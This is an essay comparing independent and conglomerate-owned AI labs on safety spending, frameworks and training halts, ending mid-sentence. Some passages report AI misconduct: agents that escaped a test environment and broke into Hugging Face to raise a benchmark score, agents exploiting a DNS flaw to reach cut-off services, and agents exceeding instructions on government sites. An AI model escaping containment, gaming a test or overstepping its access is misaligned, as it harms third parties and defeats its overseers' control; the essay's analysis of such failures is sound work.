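The AI segment's revenue rose quickly after the merger, from $2.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $7.56 billion in the third. A year earlier it had been $813 million, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). SpaceX attributed the increase mainly to new contracts for renting out computing power, its purchase of the coding-software company Cursor, and wider use of Grok. It also renamed the segment Super Intelligence.

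| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Connectivity operating profit | $1.2 billion | $1.7 billion | $2.4 billion |
| AI operating profit or loss | −$2.5 billion | −$1.3 billion | About $1 billion (estimate) |
| AI capital spending | $7.7 billion | $15.8 billion | $16.4 billion |
| Group capital spending | $10.1 billion | $18.4 billion | $19.6 billion |

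The estimate in the table comes from subtraction. The group had an operating profit of $2.79 billion in the third quarter, Gerut reports, and Connectivity accounted for $2.37 billion of it, so Space and AI together must have made about $0.4 billion. The same method suggests that Space lost about $0.6 billion in the second quarter. If Space lost the same amount in the third, the AI segment made about $1 billion.

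The segment still depends heavily on money from headquarters, even though it now makes an operating profit. The cost of a data center is deducted from that profit over several years, but SpaceX has to pay for it now. Even before running costs, the segment's third-quarter revenue was less than half of its capital spending. In the first nine months of 2026, its capital spending was $40 billion, more than three times as much as in all of 2025.

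That dependence is likely to grow. Boucher (2026) reports in *SpaceX Q3 2026* that SpaceX expects to spend $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter, which would bring the year's total to at least $83 billion. Gerut cites analysts who had expected about $70 billion.

A large part of the new revenue comes from Anthropic, one of xAI's competitors. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029, with lower fees in the first two months. At the full rate this comes to $3.75 billion a quarter, or about half of the segment's third-quarter revenue. Either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. SpaceX also warns that some customers for its computing power depend on outside investors to pay their bills. A loss of confidence in AI could therefore reduce the segment's income and make it harder for SpaceX to raise money at the same time.

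Grok itself may still lose money. The segment combines an AI lab, a business that rents data centers to other labs, a social network and a software company, so profit from the rentals could hide a loss on developing models.

### Money for safety work

After the merger, xAI no longer seems able to claim that it can't afford to test its models. A full safety program might cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, a small part of $40 billion.

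Computing power doesn't look like a hard limit either. SpaceX described the capacity it rents to Anthropic as unused, and said it could take capacity back for its own projects if necessary. But a safety experiment that needed 1% of the capacity in the Anthropic contract would cost $12.5 million a month in lost rent if SpaceX could otherwise have rented it out. A manager might not have noticed that cost when the chips were idle.

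SpaceX said in its June prospectus that it devotes significant resources to developing, testing and maintaining its AI technology. That phrase covers ordinary product work as well as safety, so we can learn little from it about safety spending. We also can't assume that safety spending grew with the budget, because xAI's business opportunities grew at the same time, and in Cohn and Deryugina's model, better opportunities draw money away from prevention.

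### xAI's promises before it had a parent

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, xAI and 15 other companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Each company was supposed to explain what level of risk it would consider intolerable and what it would do if it couldn't keep a model below that level. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model in that case.

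xAI met the deadline with a draft of eight pages. The draft applied only to future models that the company hadn't begun to develop, and xAI promised a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline, in May 2025, and published the finished framework in August.

On July 8, 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler" after xAI changed the chatbot's instructions. The next day, xAI launched Grok 4, a major new model, without the safety report that other leading labs usually publish with a new model. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized xAI. The company published a short report on Grok 4 in August, about six weeks after the launch.

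xAI fairly clearly failed the test of keeping promises when they require sacrifice. It could have waited a few weeks to find out what had gone wrong, finish its framework and publish its test results. It was competing for users and investors, so a shortage of money may have contributed, but that doesn't easily explain a six-week delay in publishing a short document.

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, says the neglect of safety was deliberate. He has sued xAI and SpaceX, claiming that xAI fired him for raising safety concerns. He now runs an AI safety think tank, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), says Kim repeatedly criticized xAI for not prioritizing safety while developing Grok. He was especially worried that the model could encourage discrimination and help spread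 information about weapons of mass destruction.

These are allegations in a lawsuit, and the companies had not commented when the suit became public. Kim left in September 2025, five months before the merger, so even if all his claims are true, they are evidence about an independent lab. SpaceX may still have to pay for what happened then, which gives it a reason to keep better records than xAI did.

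### The sexualized images

The worst scandal began in late December 2025, when users of X discovered that Grok would edit photographs of real people to undress them or put them in sexual poses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

CNN reported in January 2026 that three senior members of xAI's small safety team had left in the weeks before the scandal. We don't know whether they would have prevented it had they stayed. Building a filter that blocks requests to undress people in photographs doesn't require advanced safety research, and other companies had already done it.

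xAI first restricted image editing to paying users. In mid-January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California were investigating. When Reuters reporters tested the new limits later that month, Grok still often complied with requests for sexualized images, even when they told it that the person hadn't consented.

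All of this happened before SpaceX completed the merger on February 2, so the January restrictions are better evidence of regulators' influence than of a careful parent company's. Musk may have wanted to clean up xAI before merging it, but he would have had good reason to act anyway, because xAI was losing access to whole countries.

### What changed after the merger

SpaceX inherited legal problems from xAI. Its June prospectus mentions investigations in the United States and abroad into sexualized images of adults and children, along with proposed class-action lawsuits. In February, Ireland's data protection regulator opened an inquiry into how Grok uses personal data, including children's. The US Federal Trade Commission was already asking xAI and other companies how they had checked that their chatbots were safe companions for children and teenagers.

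SpaceX kept some of the features that attract this attention. In its prospectus, it describes a "Spicy" mode for making images and an "Unhinged" mode for voice conversations, and acknowledges that such modes increase the risk of explicit content and of images made without consent. It also warns that new laws might force it to restrict or remove them. A more cautious parent company could have dropped these modes before asking the public to invest.

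There are some signs of improvement. In September, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reported improved safeguards in a new model. These are welcome, but a company can add safeguards to a single release without delaying the launch or giving up any revenue.

SpaceX later dismissed most of the team behind Grok's image and video generator, about 60 people, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. The layoffs may have been a retreat from a dangerous business, since this product was at the center of the scandal, but they could equally have been a response to competition or an attempt to save money. If the company keeps selling the product, having fewer staff could make it less safe.

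Any improvement at xAI in 2026 may be due to California law rather than the merger. In January, a month before the merger, the state began requiring large AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. If xAI has kept its framework up to date since then, it may have done so to comply.

SpaceX acknowledged in June that it hadn't finished integrating xAI and was still setting up the management team, organization and controls that a larger company needs. It may therefore take another year or two of releases to judge fairly what SpaceX has done for safety.

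### Musk's influence and SpaceX's

Musk ran xAI before it merged with SpaceX and still directs it, although a new parent company normally changes who directs a lab. He is SpaceX's chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. Morningstar reports that he held 85.1% of the votes before the company sold shares to the public. He also controls a class of shares that carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board.

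The merger gave xAI a formal parent but did not change who has the authority to stop a training run or release. Musk can still stop either at once. If he wants to go ahead, no director has the independent backing to stop him, because he can replace the board.

Musk's views seem to matter a great deal. Former employees told The Verge in February 2026 that safety work at xAI had practically ceased, and one said Musk regarded it as censorship. They spoke anonymously, shortly after leaving, and may have had grievances, but their account is consistent with xAI's advertising of an "Unhinged" mode. A founder who dislikes safety restrictions and also controls a richer parent company can use its money to do more of what he already wanted.

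SpaceX's other businesses do give him new reasons to be careful:

- About a fifth of SpaceX's revenue in 2025 came from US government agencies, which could object to a lab that causes a scandal. Government contracts seemed to make managers more careful in Caskey and Ozel's study too.
- SpaceX carries less insurance than many other companies, so it would have to pay for more of the damage itself.
- Regulators increasingly base fines on worldwide revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, the whole group's revenue of $14.6 billion was nearly twice that of the AI segment, so a fine on that basis would also have been nearly twice as large.

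The best example of such a spillover came before the merger, in August 2024, when Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's money in the country because X had allegedly broken Brazilian law. Starlink's owner, SpaceX, was then connected to X only through Musk. So Starlink was already exposed to trouble at his other companies, and this didn't prevent Grok's failures in 2025. That is a reason to doubt that formal ownership will make him much more careful.

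Public shareholders haven't restrained Musk much so far. SpaceX's shares fell 11% after its second-quarter results, which SiliconANGLE (2026) attributed to capital spending of $18.4 billion when analysts had expected about $13 billion. SpaceX then spent more in the third quarter and announced that it would roughly double the amount in the fourth. As controlling founder, Musk protected the lab from investors who wanted to spend less, and he could protect a long safety delay in the same way if he wanted one.

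### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google is a better test of how a rich parent company behaves when no single founder runs it day to day. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, still hold a narrow majority of the votes at Alphabet, but the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is a professional manager.

For a while, Google's search business made it more careful about releasing AI. It demonstrated a capable chatbot called LaMDA in 2021 but didn't release it to the general public. In December 2022, soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, employees asked whether Google had missed its chance. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, replied that Google had more reputation to lose than a start-up, so it had to move more cautiously. People rely on Google Search for correct answers, and a chatbot that invented facts could have damaged that trust.

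Google's delay in releasing a chatbot is consistent with Shavell's argument, which predicts that a company with a lot to lose will be cautious. But Google also had a commercial reason to wait, because a chatbot that answered questions directly could have reduced its advertising revenue. It isn't possible to tell how much of the delay was due to caution and how much to protecting that revenue.

Google's restraint didn't last. In January 2023, The New York Times reported that the company planned to readjust the level of risk it was willing to take and to speed up its reviews of new AI products. Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March. In April, Bloomberg reported that a senior manager in charge of AI governance had overruled staff who thought Bard wasn't ready. She said she had passed their concerns to senior leaders, who decided that a limited, experimental launch was appropriate.

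Google had ample money throughout these months, but its incentives changed. It had been cautious partly to protect its search business, and then ChatGPT made waiting look more dangerous to that business than launching.

Google also suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people in February 2024, after the model produced historically inaccurate ones, such as racially diverse Nazi soldiers. It began restoring the feature that August. The six-month suspension shows that Google's managers can halt a product when they want to. But they acted after public ridicule, and the feature was a small part of the company's business, so we can't infer from this case whether they would hold back a leading model over a danger the public couldn't see.

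### Google DeepMind's frameworks and late reports

In April 2023, Alphabet combined DeepMind with Google's other main AI research group, after DeepMind had tried for years to gain more legal independence. The combined lab published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, nine months before the deadline set in Seoul. The framework defines levels of ability at which a model could do severe harm, for example by helping someone carry out a major cyberattack. The lab tests its models for early signs of these abilities and is supposed to add protections when they appear.

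DeepMind revised the framework in February 2025 and again in September. Both revisions mostly added to it, and neither appears to have weakened a rule just before it would apply. The February version recommended levels of protection against theft and dealt with models that might deceive their developers. The September version added large-scale manipulation to the list of dangers and called for a formal safety review before the lab released a model that had reached one of the dangerous levels.

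But the framework lets Google skip some of the measures if other developers don't adopt similar ones. This is reasonable in one sense, because one lab's precautions can't protect the world from a careless competitor. It also weakens the commitment most when Google faces the most competition.

Google's record on publishing test results is worse. At the White House in 2023, it promised to publish safety reports for significant new models. In March 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, calling the release experimental, and opened the model to free users within days. About three weeks after the release, it published a short report, which critics said had too little detail to be of much use. In August, 60 British members of parliament signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its commitments.

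The delay mattered because a fuller report later showed that the model had crossed the framework's early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google concluded that the model hadn't reached the dangerous level itself, but outsiders couldn't check that judgment during the delay, when many people were using the model.

Google was more punctual by November 2025, when it published a separate report on Gemini 3 Pro's results under the framework in the same month as the model. Public criticism is one likely reason. Google also had the money to write the earlier report on time, so the delay in March came from its priorities.

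The parent company can also change rules that matter to the lab. In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to use AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. DeepMind's founders had reportedly insisted on a ban on military use when they sold the company to Google in 2014. Demis Hassabis, a founder who still heads the lab, co-wrote the post announcing the change and argued that democracies should lead in developing AI. He may have changed his mind, but the founders' condition had lasted eleven years only because Google kept agreeing with it.

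### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta and controls about 61% of its votes, so its governance resembles SpaceX's more than Google's. Unlike SpaceX, Meta has had large amounts of spare cash from its advertising business for years, and its AI lab has never had to persuade outside investors to fund it.

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, in time for the Paris AI summit. The framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta promised to stop developing a model if it would uniquely enable one of the disasters on the framework's list and the company couldn't reduce the risk. For a less severe risk, it promised to keep the model inside the company. These promises are clear, but until a model comes close to the threshold, Meta can keep its promise to stop without giving up much.

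Meta has repeatedly reorganized its safety and AI staff. In 2023 it broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to product groups. In the summer of 2025 it put its AI work into a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and offered some researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. That October it cut about 600 jobs from the unit. A shortage of money can't have forced these cuts, which Meta said would speed up decisions.

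Meta also reduced human review of its products. NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of risks to privacy and to users, including young people. In October, Meta cut staff in its risk-review organization. It said people would still judge new and complicated cases. Automated review might well be better for routine changes, since a program applies the same rule every time. But these reviews are separate from tests of whether AI models could help people make weapons, so the cuts are better evidence about Meta's general attitude to delays than about its frontier framework.

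Reuters found a more serious failure in August 2025. Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. According to the rules document, Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. After Reuters asked about the passage, Meta removed it and said it should never have been there.

This case shows the risk of judging a lab by its review procedures, because Meta's reviewers had the authority to object and still signed off. Reuters also reported that Zuckerberg had earlier scolded managers for introducing chatbots too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. A reviewer needs unusual courage to insist on more restrictions after the person who controls the company has said that. As with xAI, the founder's wishes seem to explain the outcome better than the lab's budget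 does.

### Microsoft and Amazon

No founder controls Microsoft or Amazon. Both had published safety frameworks by February 2025. They have had less occasion to test them because they rely heavily on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and their own models have usually been less capable.

Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint board to approve the release of powerful models, but the board's power to halt a release was of little use if Microsoft could begin without asking it. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 with some Bing users in India before the board had reviewed it. Microsoft first denied this to The New York Times in 2024, then confirmed it and said that the board had approved later tests.

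In early 2023, while Microsoft was adding OpenAI's models to its products, it closed a team that had helped product designers apply the company's ethical principles. The news site Platformer reported that the team had already shrunk from about 30 people to seven. Microsoft kept a separate office that sets its rules for responsible AI, and said it had increased its overall investment in this work.

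In December 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's in-house lab, said that the company would stop developing any system that might escape human control. Microsoft can make that promise more easily than most companies, because it could keep selling OpenAI's models if it abandoned one of its own.

Amazon tested its Nova Premier model under its safety framework in 2025 and published the results. It found the model safe to release, so the framework didn't require Amazon to hold it back. Like Microsoft, Amazon would lose less than most companies by holding back a model, since its cloud customers could use Anthropic's. A parent company with a stake in another lab therefore has less to lose by being careful with its own, but if it stops work on a dangerous model, it may still profit when the other lab builds one.

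## Have independent AI labs kept their commitments better?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both weakened important safety promises, and OpenAI never delivered the computing power it pledged to safety research in 2023. But in 2026 both companies halted or delayed training of their most advanced models, even though this put them at some disadvantage. No owned lab appears to have announced anything similar. This record doesn't show that independence made the difference, because the two companies differ from the owned labs in too many other ways.

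### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company pledged that over the next four years it would give this work 20% of the computing power it had already secured.

OpenAI's pledge to safety work was smaller than it sounded, because it was 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023 and would not grow as the company secured more. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, it owed 20 units over four years, or an average of 5 a year. Once the company was using 1,000 units a year, those 5 units would be 0.5% of the total.

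Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never came close to giving it the promised 20%. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned that month. He said his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to new products. The other leader, Ilya Sutskever, left the same week, and OpenAI broke up the team less than a year after creating it.

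OpenAI had money at the time, since Microsoft had agreed to invest a reported $10 billion in January 2023. But ChatGPT was growing quickly, and the chips that could have run safety experiments could also serve customers or train the next model. Cohn and Deryugina's model of accident prevention would predict this of a company with scarce resources and suddenly better opportunities.

It is hard to say whether either lab has done better since. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the company has always devoted a substantial fraction of its efforts to AI risks, but a substantial fraction could be 5% or 40%. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that labs regularly disclose how they divide their computing power and let an independent auditor check the figures. Until labs do this, outsiders can't properly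 judge either group by the resources it commits to safety.

### Promises that got weaker

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches High until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks, and to add safeguards during development if a model reaches Critical.

OpenAI weakened this framework in April 2025. The new version allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, and would announce any such decision publicly. It also removed persuasion from the list of dangers it tracked, saying it would deal with political manipulation through its usage rules. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, noticed that the company had also narrowed a promise to test versions of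 its models given extra training for particular uses.

The Financial Times reported the same month that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, compared with months for earlier models. OpenAI said automated tests had made the process more efficient. That may be true, but the company was also trying to release models faster than its competitors.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger protection against theft for more dangerous models. On May 14, 2025, the company narrowed this requirement so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with special access to its systems. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under the stricter rules. This commitment did not survive, because Anthropic relaxed it just before it would have applied and did not replace it with anything of similar strength. The original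 rule may have been unrealistic, since it is very hard to protect a model from the engineers who work on it.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. It had promised in 2023 to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures weren't adequate for them. Time reported that under the new policy, Anthropic promised a delay only if it considered itself the leader of the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told the magazine that stopping while competitors carried on wouldn't help anyone. The company instead promised to publish regular reports on risk, which may be useful, but this is a weaker commitment than its earlier promise to stop.

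OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have now all made some of their precautions depend on what rivals do. OpenAI and Anthropic raise their own money, while Google has a wealthy parent company, so competition seems to have influenced these policies more than the source of funding did.

Some later changes went in the other direction. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework explaining how it would meet new laws in California and the European Union, and kept the first in force. In September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that labs should have to document the safety of any advanced reinforcement learning run before continuing it. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and gets rewards for doing well. OpenAI said it was still working toward a full safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence.

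### OpenAI's two halts

In July 2026, OpenAI agents trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the attack forced OpenAI to pause training.

OpenAI gave details on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It said its research had suffered "great cost and delays." Its new monitoring also used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. The 20% OpenAI promised in 2023 was for something else, research into controlling future models, but the new measures do suggest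 that it will commit substantial resources to safety when a danger is immediate.

The halt also tested the promise about Critical models. On August 7, OpenAI decided that its next model, Astra, might be Critical for cyberattacks. It began monitoring every use of the model with tools, and kept much of the work on Astra paused until it met stricter security rules. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* and released the model later that month. OpenAI therefore kept at least part of its promise when doing so was expensive. But before the attack on Hugging Face, it had not monitored all the training runs in which models could use tools.

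The second halt lasted from September 20 to October 1. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), experimental models had used a flaw in DNS, the internet's address system, to reach outside services they were supposed to be cut off from. OpenAI made the halt public several days after it began. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company had just disclosed other incidents from the summer, in which its agents went beyond their instructions while searching federal websites.

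OpenAI stopped twice in about three months, which counts in its favor. But both halts followed containment failures, the second after the company had spent weeks strengthening its defenses. We can't infer that it would stop a promising model because of a danger that had not yet caused an incident.

### Anthropic's delay

In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require such a pause. The company later became less confident. On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company wanted better alignment and protection against theft before it went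 on.

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) describes several other measures. Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety and security. It had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and had limited its own use of one model until it had done more testing. It would not use a new frontier model for research into more capable ones during the first 14 days after training it. Customers could still use the models already on sale.

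Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that his group, the AI Futures Project, used its model of AI progress to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

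Anthropic could lose six weeks and some sales on one model but barely change when dangerous AI arrives, because its researchers are still running smaller experiments and can use what they learn when the large run begins. So the delay is better evidence that Anthropic will accept a commercial loss than that it has made the world much safer.

The 14-day wait may matter more if Anthropic keeps to it. Lifland's group estimates that applying it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The two estimates aren't independent because both use the Lifland group's model. The effect is limited because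 researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse.

Outsiders also can't tell how much work Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent those weeks on later training stages anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Adler told Fortune (2026) in September that the labs' temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but the industry needed predictable ones that others could verify.

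### Who could have said no?

An independent lab has no parent company to overrule its safety staff, but its own executives can. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, which top management can accept or reject. A board committee oversees these decisions and, since the October 2025 restructuring, has also been able to stop a release.

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and the aftermath showed how weak its formal power could be. The board accused him of not being consistently candid with it, and did not mention a particular safety dispute. Almost all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and investors pressed for his return. Employees had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Within five days, Altman had returned and most of the directors who dismissed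 him had agreed to leave.

Altman's firing and reinstatement at OpenAI show that a board needs more than the legal right to give an order. If a lab depends on continued investment and on staff who own shares, investors and staff can make the order too damaging to enforce. However, the board wasn't trying to stop a dangerous model, and many employees may have supported Altman for reasons other than money.

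Executives appear to have ordered the halts of 2026 themselves, so the halts are weak evidence that the labs pass the test of authority, which is whether someone can stop work without the consent of those who would lose money. Anthropic's trust has strong formal power because it elects most of the directors, but it doesn't seem to have had to use that power against management.

In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, researcher Jacob Coxon says he left Anthropic because he thought neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him about the danger but believed the company was trying its best.

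### What investors did when Anthropic slowed down

Anthropic had been a listed company for eleven days when Amodei announced the delay. Its shares rose 15.9% that day to $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), although they might have been expected to fall if outside investors force labs to neglect safety. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that the shares had fallen below the offer price of $83 the week before.

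The announcement clearly didn't cause a panic among investors, but one day's trading doesn't prove that they reward caution. They may have been reacting to something else, or have thought that six weeks hardly mattered. Some may have liked the idea of rules that would slow Anthropic's competitors.

Before investors bought shares, Anthropic had also explained the trust's role in its prospectus and disclosed in an amended version that it had met its own policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research. The trust and the founders together control the votes, so new shareholders who want faster releases can sell their shares but can't easily replace the management.

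The listing had raised $81 billion, so Anthropic also had plenty of cash. But its behavior over the year didn't closely track how much cash it had. In February it both raised $30 billion and dropped its promise to stop.

Anthropic also has large bills that continue during a delay. Six weeks of the computing power it rents from SpaceX costs about $1.7 billion at the full rate. Anthropic can use those chips to serve customers or run safety experiments, so that sum isn't the cost of the delay. But a complete, year-long halt would leave an independent lab with such bills and perhaps too little revenue to pay them. A rich parent company could cover them more easily if it wanted to.

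The pressure may increase once analysts publish quarterly forecasts for Anthropic, since other American companies that just met their forecasts had more workplace injuries. OpenAI has avoided this for now because Altman ruled out a listing in 2026. He cited concerns about AI safety, but Hetzscholdt (2026) argues in *Why OpenAI Paused Its IPO* that heavy losses and unstable valuations were also reasons.

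### Grades from outside

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, publishes an AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, its staff used public documents and a questionnaire sent to AI companies to collect evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Independent experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale where an A is worth 4 points and a D is worth 1.

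| Company | Funding in December 2025 | Grade | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Independent | C+ | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | Independent | C+ | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | Owned by Alphabet | C | 2.08 |
| xAI | Independent | D | 1.17 |
| Z.ai | Independent | D | 1.12 |
| Meta | In-house lab | D | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek | Grew out of a hedge fund | D | 1.02 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Owned by Alibaba | D− | 0.98 |

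Leaving out DeepSeek, which fits neither group well, the four independent labs averaged 1.82 and the three owned ones 1.39. SpaceX bought xAI two months later. Counting xAI as owned changes the averages to 2.03 and 1.33 and widens the gap from 0.43 to 0.70 points, although no lab's score has changed.

The grades also predate most of the relevant events, including the weaker promise Anthropic adopted in February 2026 and all the halts. They partly reward publishing documents, which a company can do without being careful in practice. A careful company that publishes little could get a low grade.

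SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scores companies' written plans for managing risk. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. The Future of Life Institute has the same top two companies, but it puts Meta almost a full point behind Google DeepMind rather than slightly ahead. Differences between labs owned by conglomerates therefore depend a good deal on what the raters measure.

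### Why the comparison proves little

Independent labs could easily have taken the top two places in the December 2025 scores by chance. Four of the seven labs scored were independent, so if ownership had no effect, independents would take both places 29% of the time (4/7 × 3/6).

The founders may also have chosen independence because they cared about safety. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic, partly because they wanted to build AI more carefully. OpenAI's founders made it a nonprofit in 2015, partly because they feared that a company like Google would control advanced AI. Anthropic's good grades may therefore reflect its founders' priorities, and they might have run a careful lab inside a conglomerate too. xAI was independent until 2026, and its record was poor.

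Founders also differ among the owned labs. In August 2026, while OpenAI was slowing down, Mark Zuckerberg argued that the real danger was concentrating AI in a few companies, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026). He controls Meta, so the company might have taken the same position if it were a stand-alone AI lab.

The independent labs also differ from the conglomerates in age and mission, which makes the comparison even harder. Anthropic and OpenAI sell little besides AI and have said from the start that they exist to make it go well. Staff who joined for that reason could leave if their company broke a safety promise. Google and Meta were large advertising companies before they made any AI safety promises, and most of their employees don't work on AI.

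How advanced a lab's models are relative to its competitors' affects how often its promises are tested. OpenAI had to stop partly because its agents were good enough at hacking to escape. Microsoft and Amazon were less likely to face this problem because their models were weaker.

Google DeepMind is the owned lab most like the independent ones, since its models are among the most capable and its founders also worried early about AI's dangers. Its score was only 0.23 points below OpenAI's, while Meta's was almost a point below Google's. Google announced no halt in 2026, possibly because its containment worked, it slowed down without telling anyone, or it carried on when it should have stopped. Its parent's money might have contributed to any of these.

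## Does cross-subsidy make the race between AI labs more dangerous?

A race is a competition that rewards being first, so each lab gains by moving faster than its rivals. A parent's subsidy can change how much money each lab has, how many labs stay in the race and how much a lab's owner would lose in a disaster. Economists' models suggest that extra labs make the race more dangerous, that owners with more to lose usually make it safer, and that extra money can have either effect. By that reasoning, a subsidy does the most harm when it sustains a lab that would otherwise have dropped out. But none of these models includes a conglomerate, so applying them to parent companies is an inference.

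### More money for each lab

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which slows the firm down but reduces the probability that AGI ends in disaster for everyone.

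Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on how many firms are competing. Below a critical number, firms expect to gain from reaching AGI, and extra resources make it safer. Above that number, firms expect to lose by reaching AGI but race anyway, and extra resources make it more dangerous.

Dziuda, quoted by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), explains that firms can rationally race toward an expected loss because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part. Suppose the winner gains $1 trillion, a disaster costs every firm $3 trillion, and the probability of disaster is 30% whoever wins. Winning is then worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3, or minus $0.2 trillion, while losing to a rival is worth minus $0.9 trillion. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if someone is going to build it,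 each firm would rather do so itself.

The number of firms probably matters because the extra resources go to a firm's rivals too. A firm with one rival has a good chance of building AGI first, so its safety work is likely to affect the AGI that gets built. A firm with many well-funded rivals expects one of them to build AGI soon whatever it does, and its safety work protects nobody if a rival builds AGI first.

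A cross-subsidy is different because it gives more money to only one lab. If Alphabet doubled Google DeepMind's budget, DeepMind could spend more on both speed and safety, but its rivals would have to go faster on their existing budgets. It is also hard to tell whether the industry, with about a dozen leading labs, is above or below the critical number. Dziuda favors limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain so that they can afford both safety and progress, but conglomerates provide this support without any limit on how many labs compete.

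### More labs in the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Going slower leaves more time to learn about safety before models become very dangerous. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

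Each lab maximizes

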